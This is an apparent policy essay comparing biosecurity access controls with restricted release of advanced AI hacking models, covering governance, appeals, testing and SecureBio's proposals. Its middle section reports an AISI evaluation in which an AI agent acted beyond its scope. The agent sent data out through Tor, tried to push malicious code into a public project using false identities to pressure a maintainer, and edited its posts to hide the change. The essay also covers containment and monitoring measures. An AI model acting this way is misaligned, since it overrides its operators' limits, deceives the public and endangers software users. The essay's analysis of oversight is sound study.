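This is a fair challenge to restricted access, but GPT-5.5's safeguards may explain the absence of a catastrophe, since they blocked many requests that a Glasswing member could make freely. The record is also only seven months long, and by the rule of three, seven months without a catastrophe are compatible with an underlying rate as high as about five a year. The comparison gives some reason to think that strong safeguards can replace a short list of users, but little reason to think that neither is needed.

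Cyberattacks are frequent enough to count, so investigators could learn much more from them than from biological attacks. If the NCSC and the FBI recorded which model was used in each incident they examined, and AI companies checked those incidents against their logs, the public could see what share of attacks used an open model, a resold account or a restricted model. Investigators therefore have a better chance of measuring the effect of AI oversight than of biosecurity oversight, provided that someone collects the data while the restrictions are still in force.

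### Who decides

Congress wrote the Select Agent Program into law, inspectors enforce it, and federal regulations allow appeals. Anthropic and OpenAI write their own criteria for access, judge the applicants and charge the ones they approve.

A seller has a reason to approve a large customer and may also have a reason to reject a rival or a critic. No evidence shows that either company has acted on these motives, but applicants who suspect this have no independent body to complain to.

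SecureBio calls Anthropic's restriction an "ad hoc success" that "worked only because a single company chose to act responsibly." "Success" is generous, given the unpatched flaws and CISA's nine-week wait for access. The rest of the judgement is hard to dispute, because OpenAI put a nearly comparable model on general sale in the same month and no rule required either company to choose as it did.

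A law does not guarantee independence, since CDC and APHIS regulate laboratories they own. Whoever makes a decision should not also own or sell what they are deciding about. This lesson carries over to AI, and it applies more strongly to a company with revenue at stake.

Another lesson, that dangerous things belong on a statutory list, fares worse. The US government took more than 14 months to replace its gain-of-function rules after the May 2025 order. At AISI's earlier doubling rate, the length of the hacking tasks that AI models can do would grow about eightfold in that time:

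2^(14 / 4.7) ≈ 7.9

A law that named models or specified a test score would be out of date before it took effect. Congress could instead set the procedure by stating who tests a model, what a company must tell an applicant in writing when it refuses access, and how quickly an appeal must end. Technical staff could then adjust the test threshold as models improve.

SecureBio's proposals go partway in this direction, though they were written for biology. SecureBio wants independent testers to get proper access to new models, and suggests that the government require independent testing of any model it buys. Developers who submit models early and fix what the testers find would get some protection from lawsuits. SecureBio also wants a national standard that keeps advanced biological abilities from unverified users by default. Virginia has begun studying a related scheme, in which companies would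 volunteer for outside checks and earn a seal of approval.

A voluntary seal appeals most to companies that already want to look careful. It would do little to stop a developer in another country from publishing its model's weights, and any restriction works only until comparable models are published this way. Independent testing would still have been useful in the June dispute over the Fable 5 jailbreak.

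### When the approved tool attacks

Limiting access to approved users does not prevent harm that no user intended. In July 2026, AISI, one of the most trusted users any AI company has, found that Claude Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project from inside one of AISI's tests.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test that compared an old simulated network with a new one, using 122 runs across seven models. Testers left the internet on so that the agents could download tools, and switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. On the morning of 28 July, the security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within about an hour, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July.

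In the worst case, the agent tried to insert malicious code into a publicly used open-source project. It looked up the project's maintainers, then used false identities it had created to press one of them to approve the change. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the change. A member of the public who suspected the code opened it in an isolated environment. AISI found no real-world harm, but said that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on people being careful.

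AISI counted 19 such actions in 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The 21% figure is not a reliable estimate of the rate elsewhere. The runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages offering to work with others, and later agents found and reused its accounts. In some runs, a configuration error also led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without going beyond its scope. The error can't be the whole explanation, since the agent sometimes behaved this way when the task was solvable. AISI could not yet say to what extent the agent believed it was in a fictional test. For the five models with no incidents, 44 runs are still consistent with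 an incident rate of nearly 7%.

The closest case in biosecurity is the live anthrax accident at Dugway, which was also a vetted institution. But the AISI agent tried other routes when one failed, which a faulty method of killing bacteria cannot do.

Biosecurity's usual division between safety and security does not hold for AI models. At AISI nobody intended harm, but the model inside the barriers was searching for ways to finish its task, including ways its operators had not thought of. An evaluator who prepares only for accidents will underestimate such a model.

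The lesson from high-containment laboratories that barriers shouldn't depend on good behaviour inside them therefore applies even more strongly to AI models. AISI reached the same conclusion. It plans tighter limits on what its test networks can reach, monitoring that can block an action as it happens, and checks that every task has an intended solution. It had already used fine-grained network limits in its other evaluations, and admitted that it had not reconsidered open internet access quickly enough as models improved.

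Companies could ask the same of their approved customers. Anthropic already requires organisations with Red Team Access to limit outgoing connections, but a blanket block won't work because professional testers need to reach their clients' systems. A list of permitted addresses for each job, enforced outside the model, would let the tester work and stop an agent from connecting to a public software project outside the job. It would not help if the agent misbehaved inside the client's own network.

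AISI's reporting is also better than much of biosecurity's. The Select Agent Program publishes the number of releases each year but not how much risky work laboratories did, while AISI published the number of runs as well as the number of incidents. Before publishing, AISI also told GitHub, where the agent had acted. It plans an outside review by METR, a research group that tests AI models. If AI companies reported accidents among approved customers in the same form, outsiders could compare models and sets of precautions.

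### Should biology learn from cybersecurity instead?

SecureBio reverses the usual comparison by treating the Mythos episode as a warning for biology, where an AI model may soon give dangerous help and officials are even less ready for it. Scores on its index of biological ability, which combines several tests, have risen with successive generations of models. Some newer models score lower than their predecessors, but SecureBio attributes this to safeguards that make them refuse questions.

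SecureBio mainly argues that biological danger is harder to recognise. When Mythos Preview wrote a working exploit, anyone could run it and see the result. A model that helps with laboratory work might improve a novice's chances at one step and not at the next, so there may be no single moment when it becomes dangerous. SecureBio concludes that governments should set up tests, and rules for acting on the results, before a company announces such a model. It fears that an improvised response like the one in June would do far more damage in biology, where the harm from a mistake can spread from person to person.

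The argument is persuasive about timing but weaker as a reason to copy Glasswing. A software company can send a patch to all its customers within a day of writing it. A vaccine maker that learned of a new threat from a restricted model would still have to make the vaccine, test it and distribute it. If the months of lead time from Glasswing were too short for patching, a few months' warning would help even less in biology. AI companies may need to hold back models with dangerous biological capabilities for longer, or rely more on refusing dangerous requests.

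Biosecurity could learn from how cybersecurity gathers evidence. AISI can run a model on the same simulated network ten times and count the successes. Biosecurity has rarely measured its barriers this way, although the test purchases of DNA came close.

A reader commenting on SecureBio's post pointed out that biological threats have to come out of messy physical laboratories, and asked how anyone could show that a higher score makes an amateur more dangerous rather than just making the model better at tests. A trial could answer part of this. Researchers could give novices a harmless stand-in task in a real laboratory, let half of them use the model, and compare how many in each group succeed. The trial would cost far more than running a model on a simulated network, and researchers would have to repeat it as models improved.
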